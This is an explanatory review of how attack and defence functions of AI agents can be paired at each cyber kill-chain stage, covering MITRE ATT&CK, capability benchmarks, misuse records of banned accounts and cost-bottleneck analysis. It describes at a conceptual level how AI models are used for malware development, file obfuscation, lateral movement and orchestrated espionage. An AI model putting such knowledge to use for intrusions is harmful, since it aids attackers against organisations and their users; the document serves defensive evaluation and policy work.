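# Dual-use AI agents at each stage of the cyber kill chain: how attack and defence functions are mapped, and the evidence for each

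## The cyber kill chain, AI agents and dual use

Suppose a PDF reader has a flaw that lets a specially built file make it run an attacker's instructions. The program's makers want to find the flaw to fix it, and an intruder wants to find it to get into other people's computers. Until they find it, both do much the same work, and an AI system that is good at reading code and spotting mistakes helps either of them. After that, the makers have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade their customers to install it, while the intruder has to build a working attack and get it to a victim.

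Security researchers call an ability that serves both attack and defence "dual-use". Finding flaws is the obvious example, but other abilities used in an intrusion may not serve both sides. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, for instance, may not be good at recognising them. A dual-use map is a table that pairs an attack function with a defence function at each stage of an intrusion and names the capability they share, if any. The stages can come from the cyber kill chain, a model of an intrusion that the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, or from MITRE ATT&CK, a much larger catalogue of what intruders do. The capabilities are those of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps instead of answering one question.

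### The seven stages

"Kill chain" is a military term. US targeting doctrine divides an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and the word "chain" is there because a failure at any link stops the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer networks. They had in mind well-funded groups that go after the same organisation for years, and they divided an intrusion by such a group into seven stages:

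1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses and social connections from public websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to a program for remote access and packs them into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the intruder gets the package to the target, which in the cases that Lockheed Martin's incident team saw between 2004 and 2010 mostly meant email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
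4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, usually through a flaw in an application or operating system, though sometimes because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the intruder places a lasting means of remote access on the machine.
6. Command-and-control (C2): the compromised machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, and from then on the intruder can direct it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, typically copying data out, but possibly damaging it or moving on to other machines.

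The kill chain describes an attack but was designed for defenders. The paper that introduced it criticises the incident response of the time for starting only after a break-in and assuming that a fixable flaw was to blame. It sets the seven stages against six verbs from US military doctrine (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) and fills the resulting grid with defences, leaving the "destroy" column empty. At delivery, an alert member of staff can detect the attack. At exploitation, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch denies it, and a memory protection can disrupt it once it has started. At the command-and-control (C2) stage, defenders can slow the intruder's connection or redirect it somewhere harmless. At the last stage, they can deceive the intruder with a honeypot, a decoy system that holds nothing of value.

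This grid already pairs attack with defence at every stage. A dual-use map adds the question of whether the two sides need the same skill, which a network defender in 2011 had little reason to ask. Writing an exploit and installing a patch, for example, can share a row in the grid without implying that one person or model would be good at both.

The argument for working through the whole chain is that an intruder has to get past every stage, so a single working defence anywhere stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine what they blocked and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and delivery infrastructure. The defences at those two stages fail, but another one holds. By June the defenders have protections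 in place from weaponization through to C2. The group's reuse of old material gives the defenders their chance, and Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, repeat the common opposing view that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. The two claims are compatible because an attacker must get through every stage of a single intrusion, while a defender facing a thousand intrusions must stop every one. But the 2011 argument also assumes that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their operations affordable. That assumption weakens if AI makes new tools cheap. Li and Zhu expect something similar, with attacking agents able to try many routes in parallel and change tactics quickly, while defenders still have to limit false alarms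 and keep services running.

### What the chain leaves out

Most criticism of the chain concerns the weight it gives each stage. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, noted that the first six stages cover getting in and take relatively little time, whereas the seventh can take months and thousands of small steps. Several stages also presuppose malware, which an employee stealing data or an outsider logging in with a stolen password does not need. Engel was concerned that organisations that follow the chain spend their effort on the network's boundary and have little with which to find an intruder who is already inside. Malone (2016), in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, quotes a similar view from Patrick Reidy, who had spoken on insider threats at the FBI and thought the chain excellent for external attacks but not quite right for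 insiders.

Lockheed Martin's own experience gives the critics some support. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes how the company found an intruder in its network around May or June 2011, a few months after a breach at the security firm RSA. The article presents the episode as a success for the kill chain. Yet the company's director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, admitted that "we almost missed" the intruder, who was using valid credentials.

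Engel went too far in calling the first three stages irrelevant in practice, arguing that defenders cannot directly influence them. The 2011 grid has entries for all three, and delivery in particular has to pass through mail systems and web proxies that the defender controls.

Another criticism of the kill chain is that it puts its seven stages in one fixed sequence. Microsoft notes in an explainer that attackers don't always follow every stage. *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model*, a technical report from Royal Holloway (2022), gives the example of an intruder in a company's cloud network who surveys the part they have reached, moves to another machine, finds that it gives access to a further part, surveys that, and moves again. The intruder can keep alternating between surveying and moving, but the kill chain puts all of this in one stage. The chain also depends on a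 boundary between the inside and outside of a network, and cloud services make that boundary less clear.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began ATT&CK in 2013 to describe this neglected part, what intruders do on a Windows network once they are in. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as the "why" and the "how" of an action. Gaining initial access is a tactic, and phishing is one technique for achieving it. Techniques can have sub-techniques, such as phishing with a link in a message written for one particular person. The tactics have no set order, and an intrusion need not include all of them. MITRE regards ATT&CK as complementary to the kill chain and more detailed.

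MITRE ATT&CK is much more detailed than the kill chain. Its first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone in the October 2026 release. Few people will read a map with several hundred rows, but a map with only the kill chain's seven stages puts nearly everything that happens after a break-in into the last row.

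The entries come mainly from public reports of real incidents. An entry therefore means that somebody has seen an intruder take that action, or at least that public research made it look likely soon. A gap may only mean that nobody has reported the action. Listed actions can also have legitimate uses. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) mentions a routine command that displays a computer's network settings. It is in the catalogue because intruders use it to work out where they are in a network, but technicians use it every day to fix connections, and an alarm at each use would overwhelm the security team. A single entry can therefore be dual-use, and defenders can tell an intruder from a technician only by the context.

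### What makes an AI system an agent

Li and Zhu describe an agent as a set of connected parts. A language model does the reasoning, interpreting the request and planning. A memory stores earlier results. Tools let the model look things up or make changes, and the environment, such as a website or company network, sends back what happens. A person can set the goal, correct the plan or keep a veto. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

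If a librarian wants to remove dead links from the library's website, a chatbot can only explain how to check them. An agent with a web browser can open the pages, follow the links and record the results. When forty links in a row fail, it retries one that worked earlier, finds that the site is blocking it for sending too many requests, waits, and starts again more slowly. It then gives the librarian a list of the links that are actually dead and asks for approval before changing anything.

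Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts, reads the result and revises its plan. A mistake in a chatbot's answer stays there until a person notices it, whereas an agent may catch its own. This checking can fail. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, tested a system in which one model checked another's work on simulated intrusions, and found that the checkers were often vague and too optimistic about whether a step had succeeded.

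Definitions of AI agents differ on how much human involvement they allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight", while Li and Zhu include the human as one component and let the degree of autonomy vary with the risk. The difference matters for defence because an agent allowed to disconnect an infected machine without approval responds faster, but it can also disconnect the wrong machine.

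The same model can do more with better scaffolding, which complicates any claim about what a model can do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers some evidence from actual misuse. It uses ATT&CK's categories to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and it gives each account a risk score. The group behind one espionage campaign used 30 techniques and scored 100, the maximum, while several low-scoring accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out for its scaffolding, which let the model link the stages together with little human direction. ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of orchestration at the time. Its October 2026 release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

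### Dual use, and who needs a map of it

OpenAI writes that defensive and offensive cyber work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", which is the basic case for calling cyber capabilities dual-use. A map of attack and defence functions is meant to show where this is true, so it needs capabilities narrow enough to test, such as finding a memory error in a file reader. Li and Zhu's map includes autonomous exploration, contextual reasoning and adaptive learning among the capabilities both sides share, and these are so general that the claim could hardly be false.

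The dual-use label also doesn't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more. The makers of the PDF reader and the intruder may find the flaw on the same day with the same model. But the makers' customers are safe only once they have installed the fix, and the intruder needs to find only one customer who hasn't installed it.

AI developers draw up such maps because they have to decide which requests their models will help with, and for whom. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used their results to adjust its detection systems. On its most capable models, the company blocks some activities outright, such as developing ransomware. It sends higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do through a Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can continue it. OpenAI made a similar division for GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards, while verified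 defenders got more precise ones for tasks such as reviewing code for security and analysing malware. Both arrangements depend on deciding which tasks belong in which group, and a mistake can help attackers or hinder defenders. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can be hard to restrict harmful uses without slowing defensive work, including work on agents that find flaws before attackers do.

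Government evaluators map models' abilities onto the kill chain to learn which parts of an attack the models can already do and where they get stuck. A stage that holds up the whole attack is the one to check in the next model. Lohrasbi and colleagues, most of whom work at Canada's National Research Council, tested six leading models in two scenarios that involved moving through a company-like network. The models had the most trouble obtaining credentials and getting from one machine to the next.

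Security teams were using attack catalogues long before AI agents. Strom and colleagues describe using them to check which known techniques an organisation would fail to notice, to plan exercises in which one team imitates a particular group of intruders, and to compare security products before buying them. They add that covering every technique is unrealistic, so a team has to choose which ones to cover based on the intruders it expects. With AI agents, the team also has to work out which techniques have become easier for those intruders and which defensive jobs it can hand to an agent of its own.

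## Pairing attack and defence functions at each stage

The closest thing to a complete dual-use map is a table by Li and Zhu, which lists what an attacker's agent and a defender's agent could do at each part of the kill chain. At weaponization, the attacker's agent writes exploits and malware, while the defender's agent reproduces exploits and writes patches. At delivery, the attacker's agent tailors phishing messages to their recipients, while the defender's agent filters out messages that look unusual. The table's seven rows differ slightly from Lockheed Martin's seven stages, because installation and C2 share a row and an added row covers attacks on people, such as faked voices and persuasive chatbots. Li and Zhu pair these attacks with training and other forms of cognitive defence, which means protecting people's judgement from manipulation.

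The table doesn't show what the two sides share, but in their text Li and Zhu credit both sides with the same few general capabilities at every stage. They give three pairs as examples: exploit discovery and exploit mitigation, social engineering and cognitive defence, and C2 and counter-C2 (finding, blocking, seizing or misleading the intruder's line of control). The two sides have more in common in some pairs than in others. Attackers and defenders both have to understand a flaw to exploit or fix it, but a defender can cut a compromised machine off from its controller without being able to control such a machine.

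Li and Zhu also describe defence as a series of responses to attack: monitoring responds to reconnaissance, containment to exploitation, and automated recovery to an intruder's attempt to stay. This is a fair description, but responding to an attack may take different skills from carrying it out, so an agent that can do one can't necessarily do the other.

*Impact of Generative AI on the Cyber Kill Chain*, an MIT student report by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, keeps the original seven stages and gives the attacker and defender a goal at each. At installation, for example, the attacker wants a lasting backdoor, and the defender sets permissions properly and audits what gets installed. The students ran one simulation per stage with OpenAI's o3 model. Five were attack tasks and two were defensive. The students classed one defensive task, reviewing the code of a deliberately flawed web application,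 under exploitation, and the other, explaining Windows event logs, under C2. No stage was tested from both sides, so the simulations can't show that any pair in the table shares a capability. The students also worked only on their own devices, with no real defences to get past.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) took eight defensive capabilities, plus the generation of text, images and other media, and asked how an attacker could use each. Reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code, helps an attacker understand a target. Software that configures machines automatically could install malware on them. Guo and colleagues call such pairs "equivalence classes". Their table lists only what attackers could gain from defensive tools, not what defenders could gain from offensive ones, so "equivalence"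 is too strong a term.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted research papers on security agents into separate offensive and defensive sequences, without pairing the functions. The offensive sequence runs from reconnaissance to exfiltration (copying data out), and the defensive one runs from detection to response. A paper could count at several stages. On the offensive side, 52 papers covered finding flaws and 50 covered exploitation, but only 2 covered persistence (keeping access to a machine) and 3 covered exfiltration. On the defensive side, detection had the most papers, with 27, while response had 6. A seven-row map based on this literature will therefore have many sources for some rows and almost none for others.

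In the same survey, Shahriar and colleagues class 60 of 113 systems that apply agents to security (53.1%) as having capabilities that are "directly offensive or broadly dual use". This figure doesn't show how many systems serve both sides, because it also includes systems that only attack. It would be the same if 60 systems only attacked and the other 53 only defended. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the field is a shared space of capabilities rather than a clean split between attackers and defenders.

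Elsewhere in the survey, Shahriar and colleagues classify 47 systems as offensive because they cover only attack stages. Those 47 presumably belong to the 60. If so, at most 13 systems, or about one in nine of the 113, are dual-use in the narrower sense of covering both attack and defence stages. The larger figure still has some justification, because many of the attacking systems do penetration testing, in which a network's owner has somebody attack it to find its weaknesses, and the owner would call that defence.

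### Stages, tactics or capabilities as rows

The main reason to use kill-chain stages as rows is that an attack has to get through them. A mapper can ask which stage takes the attacker the most resources and whether AI has reduced them, which an unordered list of skills wouldn't allow. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) collects representative attack chains and identifies bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker and give the defender the best chance to interfere. For this work, the researchers also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks.

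Published mappings differ on which functions belong to which stage. Lockheed Martin counted moving from one machine to another as part of the last stage, while Li and Zhu put it under exploitation. Zhang and colleagues have the defender watch for it in the last stage, but the logs in their C2 simulation came from attacks in which intruders moved between machines and gained extra privileges. Guo and colleagues file privilege escalation (getting more rights on a machine than one should have) under C2, while Li and Zhu file it under exploitation. So a finding that AI helps with C2 may concern the channel to the intruder's server or something else that happened after the break-in. A map is usable only if each row lists the functions it includes.

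ATT&CK's tactics separate many of these functions, and security teams already sort their observations by them. Anthropic reports that all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in its study of banned accounts fitted ATT&CK's categories. But a table with a row for each tactic can list every step of an operation without showing the orchestration that links them, and that orchestration distinguished the most dangerous users.

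A third option is to organise the mapping by area of capability instead of by stage. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, uses five main areas: reconnaissance, developing tools and malware, using tools, operational security, and "infection vectors", the ways of getting into a system. This suits AI developers, who test and restrict what a model can do at any stage. It also avoids listing the same ability, such as writing small programs, under every stage. But an area, like a stage, can group different kinds of activity. Infection vectors include both finding flaws in code and tricking people into downloading malware, and there is no reason to expect these to relate to defence in the same way.

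All of these rows come from the attacker's side. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defensive uses of agents by whether they come before, during or after a breach, and by the six functions of a defence framework from the US standards agency NIST: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These categories include work that attack stages tend to hide. For example, deciding who may approve an emergency shutdown is part of defence but has no counterpart in an attack. Anyone who requires an entry in both columns will either leave such work out or invent an attack function to match it.

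The kill chain's seven stages are probably the best compromise for mapping dual use, because they are few enough to read and keep the order of the attack. But each row needs a specific pair of attack and defence functions, because the stage name alone does very little to identify them.

### Broad abilities or narrow tasks

The mapper also has to decide how broadly to define a capability. Lazer and colleagues name planning, memory, tool use and cooperation between agents as features that help both attackers and defenders. A good reason to include abilities this broad is that an agent that plans better may improve at every stage at once, and a map of narrow tasks would show many small changes without their common cause. Irregular acknowledges that weak planning and orchestration often hold models back in its tests.

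Even so, Irregular leaves these abilities out of its list because they aren't specific to cybersecurity. It leaves out general coding skill for a similar reason. Coding skill probably correlates with cyber ability, but so does reading English, and a list that included every such skill would have no clear limit.

Irregular also distinguishes a capability from the setting in which it is used. Reconnaissance before an attack may mean reading a company's website and searching for its employees. Inside the network, it may mean using configuration files to work out how the network is structured. These tasks have a similar purpose but involve entirely different work. A map that combines them under one "reconnaissance" entry would let a model's success with public websites count as evidence about its behaviour inside a network.

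It makes sense to list planning and coding once, above the table, because they could affect every row, and to keep the rows for tasks narrow enough to test. A task is narrow enough if the mapper can state what the agent receives, what it has to produce and how to tell whether it succeeded. For example, "adaptive learning" is too broad, but "given the source code of a file reader, find an error that lets a file overwrite memory" is narrow enough.

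### Same task, shared skill or opposed tasks

Once both functions in a pair are this specific, the mapper can sort the pair by describing each function without saying who performs it or why. If the descriptions are the same up to an identifiable point, the pair is the same task. If they differ but both functions depend on the same particular knowledge, so that a model without it would fail at both, the pair is a shared skill. If one function works against the other, and being good at one gives little reason to expect success at the other, they are opposed tasks.

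In the PDF reader example, finding the flaw is the same task for the makers and the intruder. Writing a patch and writing an exploit are different tasks, but Guo and colleagues pair them because both require a model to understand and write code. A patch has to be written more carefully than an exploit, which only has to work on the target.

"Operational security" and "threat detection" are harder to place. Irregular defines operational security as staying hidden during an operation and afterwards. It involves a different task from threat detection, though the two sit naturally side by side in a two-column table because both concern whether anybody notices the intruder. The intruder knows what they want to do and has to choose a way of doing it that won't attract attention. The defender has to pick out the few records that matter from perhaps thousands of machines, where nearly all the records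 come from people doing their jobs, without flooding the security team with false alarms.

Attackers and defenders both benefit from knowing what monitoring software records, and a more detailed map could list that knowledge separately as a shared skill. But it is a small part of either job. Evidence that a model can act without leaving a trace isn't evidence that it can sort through a million log entries, or vice versa. The pair as a whole belongs under opposed tasks, at least until somebody tests the same models on both and finds that the two abilities improve together.

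Guo and colleagues count threat detection as dual-use because attackers can use it to develop better ways of evading it. Attackers do benefit, but the benefit comes from having the detector itself. Li and Zhu describe a cycle in malware detection in which attackers alter their programs until the detector misses them, defenders retrain the detector, and attackers adapt again. A detector could help attackers in this way even if the model inside it could not disguise anything. A map should record this kind of dual use separately from same-task pairs, where the attacker and the defender want the same answer from the model. A company might address the detector problem by limiting who can query the detector, but no such limit would separate the two sides of a same-task pair.

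Penetration testing also needs separate treatment, because it can make any row look dual-use. A tester hired by the network's owner may go through every stage that an intruder would, so listing penetration testing as a defence function would make attack and defence the same task in all seven rows. That would be accurate but almost useless, because it would show only that rehearsing an attack requires the ability to attack, not whether the model can also repair what the rehearsal exposes. PenHeal, a system that Li and Zhu describe, uses one agent to attack and another to choose repairs. Penetration testing therefore belongs above the table, next to planning and coding.

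The table below applies the test to one pair of functions at each stage. The relations are provisional, and choosing different functions could change them.

| Stage | Attack function | Defence function | What both sides need | Provisional relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out what an outsider can learn about an organisation and its systems | Find out what one's own organisation exposes to outsiders | The ability to collect and connect scattered public information | Same task, until one side uses the information and the other removes or protects it |
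| Weaponization | Find a flaw and build an exploit | Find a flaw and write a patch | An understanding of how the program fails | Same task up to a confirmed flaw, then shared skill |
| Delivery | Write a message that deceives its recipient | Recognise the message and warn the recipient | Knowledge of what makes a deception convincing | Shared skill |
| Exploitation | Get code to run on the target's machine | Block the code or confine it | Some knowledge of the machine's protections | Opposed tasks |
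| Installation | Keep access to the machine after a restart | Find and remove whatever provides that access | Knowledge of where a system lets programs start by themselves | Shared skill |
| Command-and-control | Direct compromised machines without attracting attention | Find, block, seize or mislead the channel | Some knowledge of how the channel works | Opposed tasks |
| Actions on objectives | Copy, alter or destroy data | Limit the damage and restore service | Knowledge of which data and systems matter | Opposed tasks |

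The table classes installation as a shared skill because an intruder who wants to survive a restart and a defender who wants to remove the intruder have to know many of the same places in an operating system. If the attack function were "keep the program hidden", the pair would resemble operational security and threat detection, and "opposed tasks" would fit better. The last row also includes some common work, because both sides may need to find out where an organisation keeps its most valuable files, but this is only a small part of stealing the files or getting a hospital's computers running again.

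The two rows in which attacker and defender begin with the same task both cover early stages, before the intruder has touched the victim's machines. From delivery onwards, the attacker is trying to get something past the defender. A model's developer can't tell from an early task alone whether an attacker or a defender is asking for help, but later requests may reveal more.

### When a shared word hides two abilities

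A map can seem to show dual use only because it describes an attack function and a defence function with the same word. "Reasoning" is the word most likely to cause this. Li and Zhu count contextual reasoning among the capabilities that serve both sides, and Shahriar and colleagues describe "reasoning about how systems fail" as the common foundation of attack and defence. But an attacker reasons about how to get into a network, while an analyst reasons about what a suspicious program has done, and a model that gets better at one won't necessarily get better at the other.

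*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gives a reason for doubt. It tested models on two defensive tasks. For malware analysis, the researchers ran real malware in an isolated environment, gave the models the logs and asked 609 multiple-choice questions about them. For threat intelligence, the models had to draw conclusions from reports on attackers. A question could have several correct options, and a model scored only if it chose all of them and no others.

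Larger and newer models tended to do better. But "reasoning models", which spend extra computation working through a problem before answering, didn't get the boost they get in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't trained them to reason about this kind of security analysis.

The scores on the malware questions, 23% to 34%, are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. The strict marking may also have hidden some partial improvement. The team didn't test the models on attacks, so the results can't show that reasoning helps attackers more. They do show that a gain in "reasoning" in one field may not carry over to another. Suppose a mapper has written "reasoning" in the installation row, and marks both attackers and defenders as stronger when a new model does much better at mathematics. A defender who has to work out what a piece of malware did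 to a machine may still have gained nothing.

The word "memory" can mislead in the same way. Shahriar and colleagues found that designers of attacking agents mainly want them to keep track of a long series of steps, including what they have tried and what they planned to do next. Designers of defensive agents mainly want them to find the relevant evidence in large stores of logs and reports. Attacking agents typically fail by planning badly or losing track of their steps, while defensive agents typically raise false alarms or report things that aren't there. Helping an agent follow a plan for longer would directly address the attacker's problem but might not reduce the defender's false alarms.

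A mapper can catch most of these mistakes by replacing the shared word with the work each side has to do. For example, "both sides use memory" becomes "the attacker's agent keeps track of its plan, and the defender's agent searches old logs". If the two descriptions no longer match, the original entry paired the functions only because they shared a word.

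## What counts as evidence for an entry

Once a row pairs two specific functions, the mapper has to say how much AI agents can contribute to each. On the attack side of weaponization, for example, "AI helps intruders write malware" could mean that a model has written malware in a test, that criminals ask models for it, or that malware written with a model's help has got into someone's network. Good evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, treats the available measures as complementary and warns against putting them on one scale or reading them as the probability of a real incident.

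### What each kind of evidence can show

The most common test of attacking ability is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, where the agent can reach it only by exploiting a security weakness. Cybench, a widely used set, has 39 such challenges from four hacking competitions, on subjects such as cryptography and web applications. A flag is almost impossible to guess, so an agent that finds one in the intended way can do that task.

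A model that scores well on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges may not be able to do much else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the safety testing of a new model, says that its CTF challenges are isolated from any network and don't test keeping access to a machine or attacking well-defended targets. It calls a strong score "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers. "Necessary" is too strong for some rows of a map, because a model could help a fraudster write convincing emails without being able to solve any of the challenges.

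A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to link many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges alongside 95 narrow tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A range can show whether an agent keeps track of what it has found, whether it recovers from its mistakes and, if it fails, where it got stuck. But a range with no defenders can't show whether a security team would have noticed the agent early and disconnected it.

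Records of misuse come from AI companies, which can see what people ask their models to do. They show demand and sometimes what the model produced, but the company often can't tell whether the user went on to attack anybody. Incident reports document a victim and some damage, but it is hard to work out what AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such reports rarely allow confident attribution, because a trend may have causes unrelated to AI. If a company detects twice as many fraudulent emails as last year, criminals may be using a model, there may be more criminals, or the company may have bought a better filter.

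The best evidence for the defence column would be measured results from real use, such as how many of an agent's alarms were genuine, how long it took to contain an intruder, and whether its repairs held. A few organisations publish case studies. UK AISI, for example, lists one from July 2026 in which its engineers used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. A case study can show that a method worked in one setting, but showing how much AI added would require a comparison with the same team working without it. Organisations have little reason to publish comparisons that come out badly.

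Expert opinion is easier to find. Cybersecurity Dive reports a survey in which more than eight in ten respondents thought AI would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about, while 57% thought it was helping attackers more in the near term. Both views may be right, but they can't support an entry because they aren't measurements.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study of banned accounts is the fullest example of the evidence a misuse record can provide. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find the 832 accounts, which it banned over the year to March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and identified the techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

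Most of the activity was preparation. Claude was used by 574 accounts (69%) for the ATT&CK category of developing capabilities, and 560 accounts used it to work on malware. About 65% of accounts got help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving between machines inside a network, which made up 0.7% of all observations.

We can't tell from a count of requests whether AI is good at writing malware and bad at moving through networks. The figures are consistent with that, but they would look the same if most of these people never got into a network, preferred to do the delicate part by hand, or used another company's model for it. Lohrasbi and colleagues' tests, in which models did struggle to change machines, are better evidence about ability, though only for the models they tested.

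Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score adds up three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts instead, so a zero in any part makes the whole risk zero.

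Guru and colleagues chose to add the scores rather than multiply them because they wanted to catch incomplete cases. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who, while experimenting, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose each part ran from 0 to 10 and this user got 0 for threat profile, 8 for the model's contribution and 7 for potential impact (the numbers are invented). Multiplying these scores gives 0, so the case would be missed, while adding them gives 15 out of 30, enough for somebody to look at it. The same applies to a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim.

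This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues point out. The rise from 33% to 56% is therefore not a rise in successful attacks or in damage.

Some of the other findings may also partly reflect how the score works. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and the study treats lateral movement as the strongest marker of a dangerous user. But lateral movement is also one of the activities with the highest risk weight in the study's scoring. If those weights feed into an account's score, part of the association results from the scoring itself. The team checked whether technical skill raised the same problem, and found that removing it from the score left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, but that check doesn't rule out the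 problem for lateral movement.

The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught. A criminal who wrote malware with Claude and ran the intrusion with another provider's model therefore appears only as a malware writer, and people who hide their purpose well are missing. If Anthropic got better at catching sophisticated users during the year, the share of risky accounts would have risen even if users' behaviour hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they don't think it explains everything, because more users were also asking for help with work inside networks. For instance, searches for the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while capability development fell by 12%.

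Finally, the team selected accounts with enough detail to classify. This probably favours people who used Claude heavily, which may partly explain why the median account used as many as 16 techniques. It also means that 832 isn't a count of malicious users, and the study's claim that their number is growing needs other support.

The study is strong evidence that hundreds of people had used a commercial model for malware work by March 2026. It is weaker evidence about what models can't do. It provides no evidence for the defence column of the map because it covers banned accounts, and providers don't ban users for securing their own networks.

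### Bottlenecks

Even if the mapper establishes that AI greatly reduces the resources needed for some stage of an attack, the reduction may hardly matter if that stage already needed few. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* brought this reasoning into AI evaluation in 2025, and most later work on bottlenecks in AI-assisted attacks builds on it or resembles it.

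The DeepMind researchers started from records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving over 20 countries. They used these and other incident data to select seven types of attack, then looked for the stages of each that AI could make cheaper. The seven types were phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through previously unknown flaws. Some of the records of attempts are ambiguous. One example filed under command-and-control is a question any web developer might ask about login tokens and routing rules in Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building websites.

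To estimate the cost of each stage, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days of work each stage would take a Google security specialist of median skill without AI, plus any direct expenses. The team converted the days to money and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

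| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command-and-control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to be averages over all thirteen attacks, including those in which a stage was cheap. They are rough, because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and SolarWinds alone raises the last stage's share from 11.0% to 17.6%. These attacks were also exceptional, and weaponization may cost next to nothing for a criminal who buys ready-made malware and sends it to a million people.

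If a stage makes up a share *s* of the total work in an attack and AI removes a fraction *r* of that stage's work, the attacker saves *s* × *r* of the total. In an attack that takes 100 days of work, with 10 days on reconnaissance and 50 on building an exploit, an agent that cuts reconnaissance by 90% saves 9% of the total, while one that halves the work on the exploit saves 25%. With the same staff, the attacker could run about 10% more attacks in the first case and 33% more in the second. A map that recorded only the percentage improvement at each stage would rank the reconnaissance agent higher, even though it saves the attacker less work.

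The bottleneck also moves. After the exploit work has halved, it makes up a third of the remaining 75 days, and stages that looked minor take a larger share. Data on how much of the time each stage took in attacks before 2024 will therefore become less useful as AI changes how long the stages take.

I would not apply the calculation to every attacker.

Measuring a model's effect as a percentage of the old cost assumes that attackers could have completed every stage without it, only more slowly. When a model writes an exploit for a beginner who could never have written one, it removes a barrier, and there is no old cost to compare against.

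The framework came with a test of 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of them, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best at staying undetected (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6%). These scores are now out of date. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), a newer model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in a "key skills" benchmark that grew out of the framework. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a harder second version from start to finish. By then, the company had retired its other cyber tests because they added little. It had kept the cost analysis and used experts' estimates for each kill-chain stage to interpret the scores.

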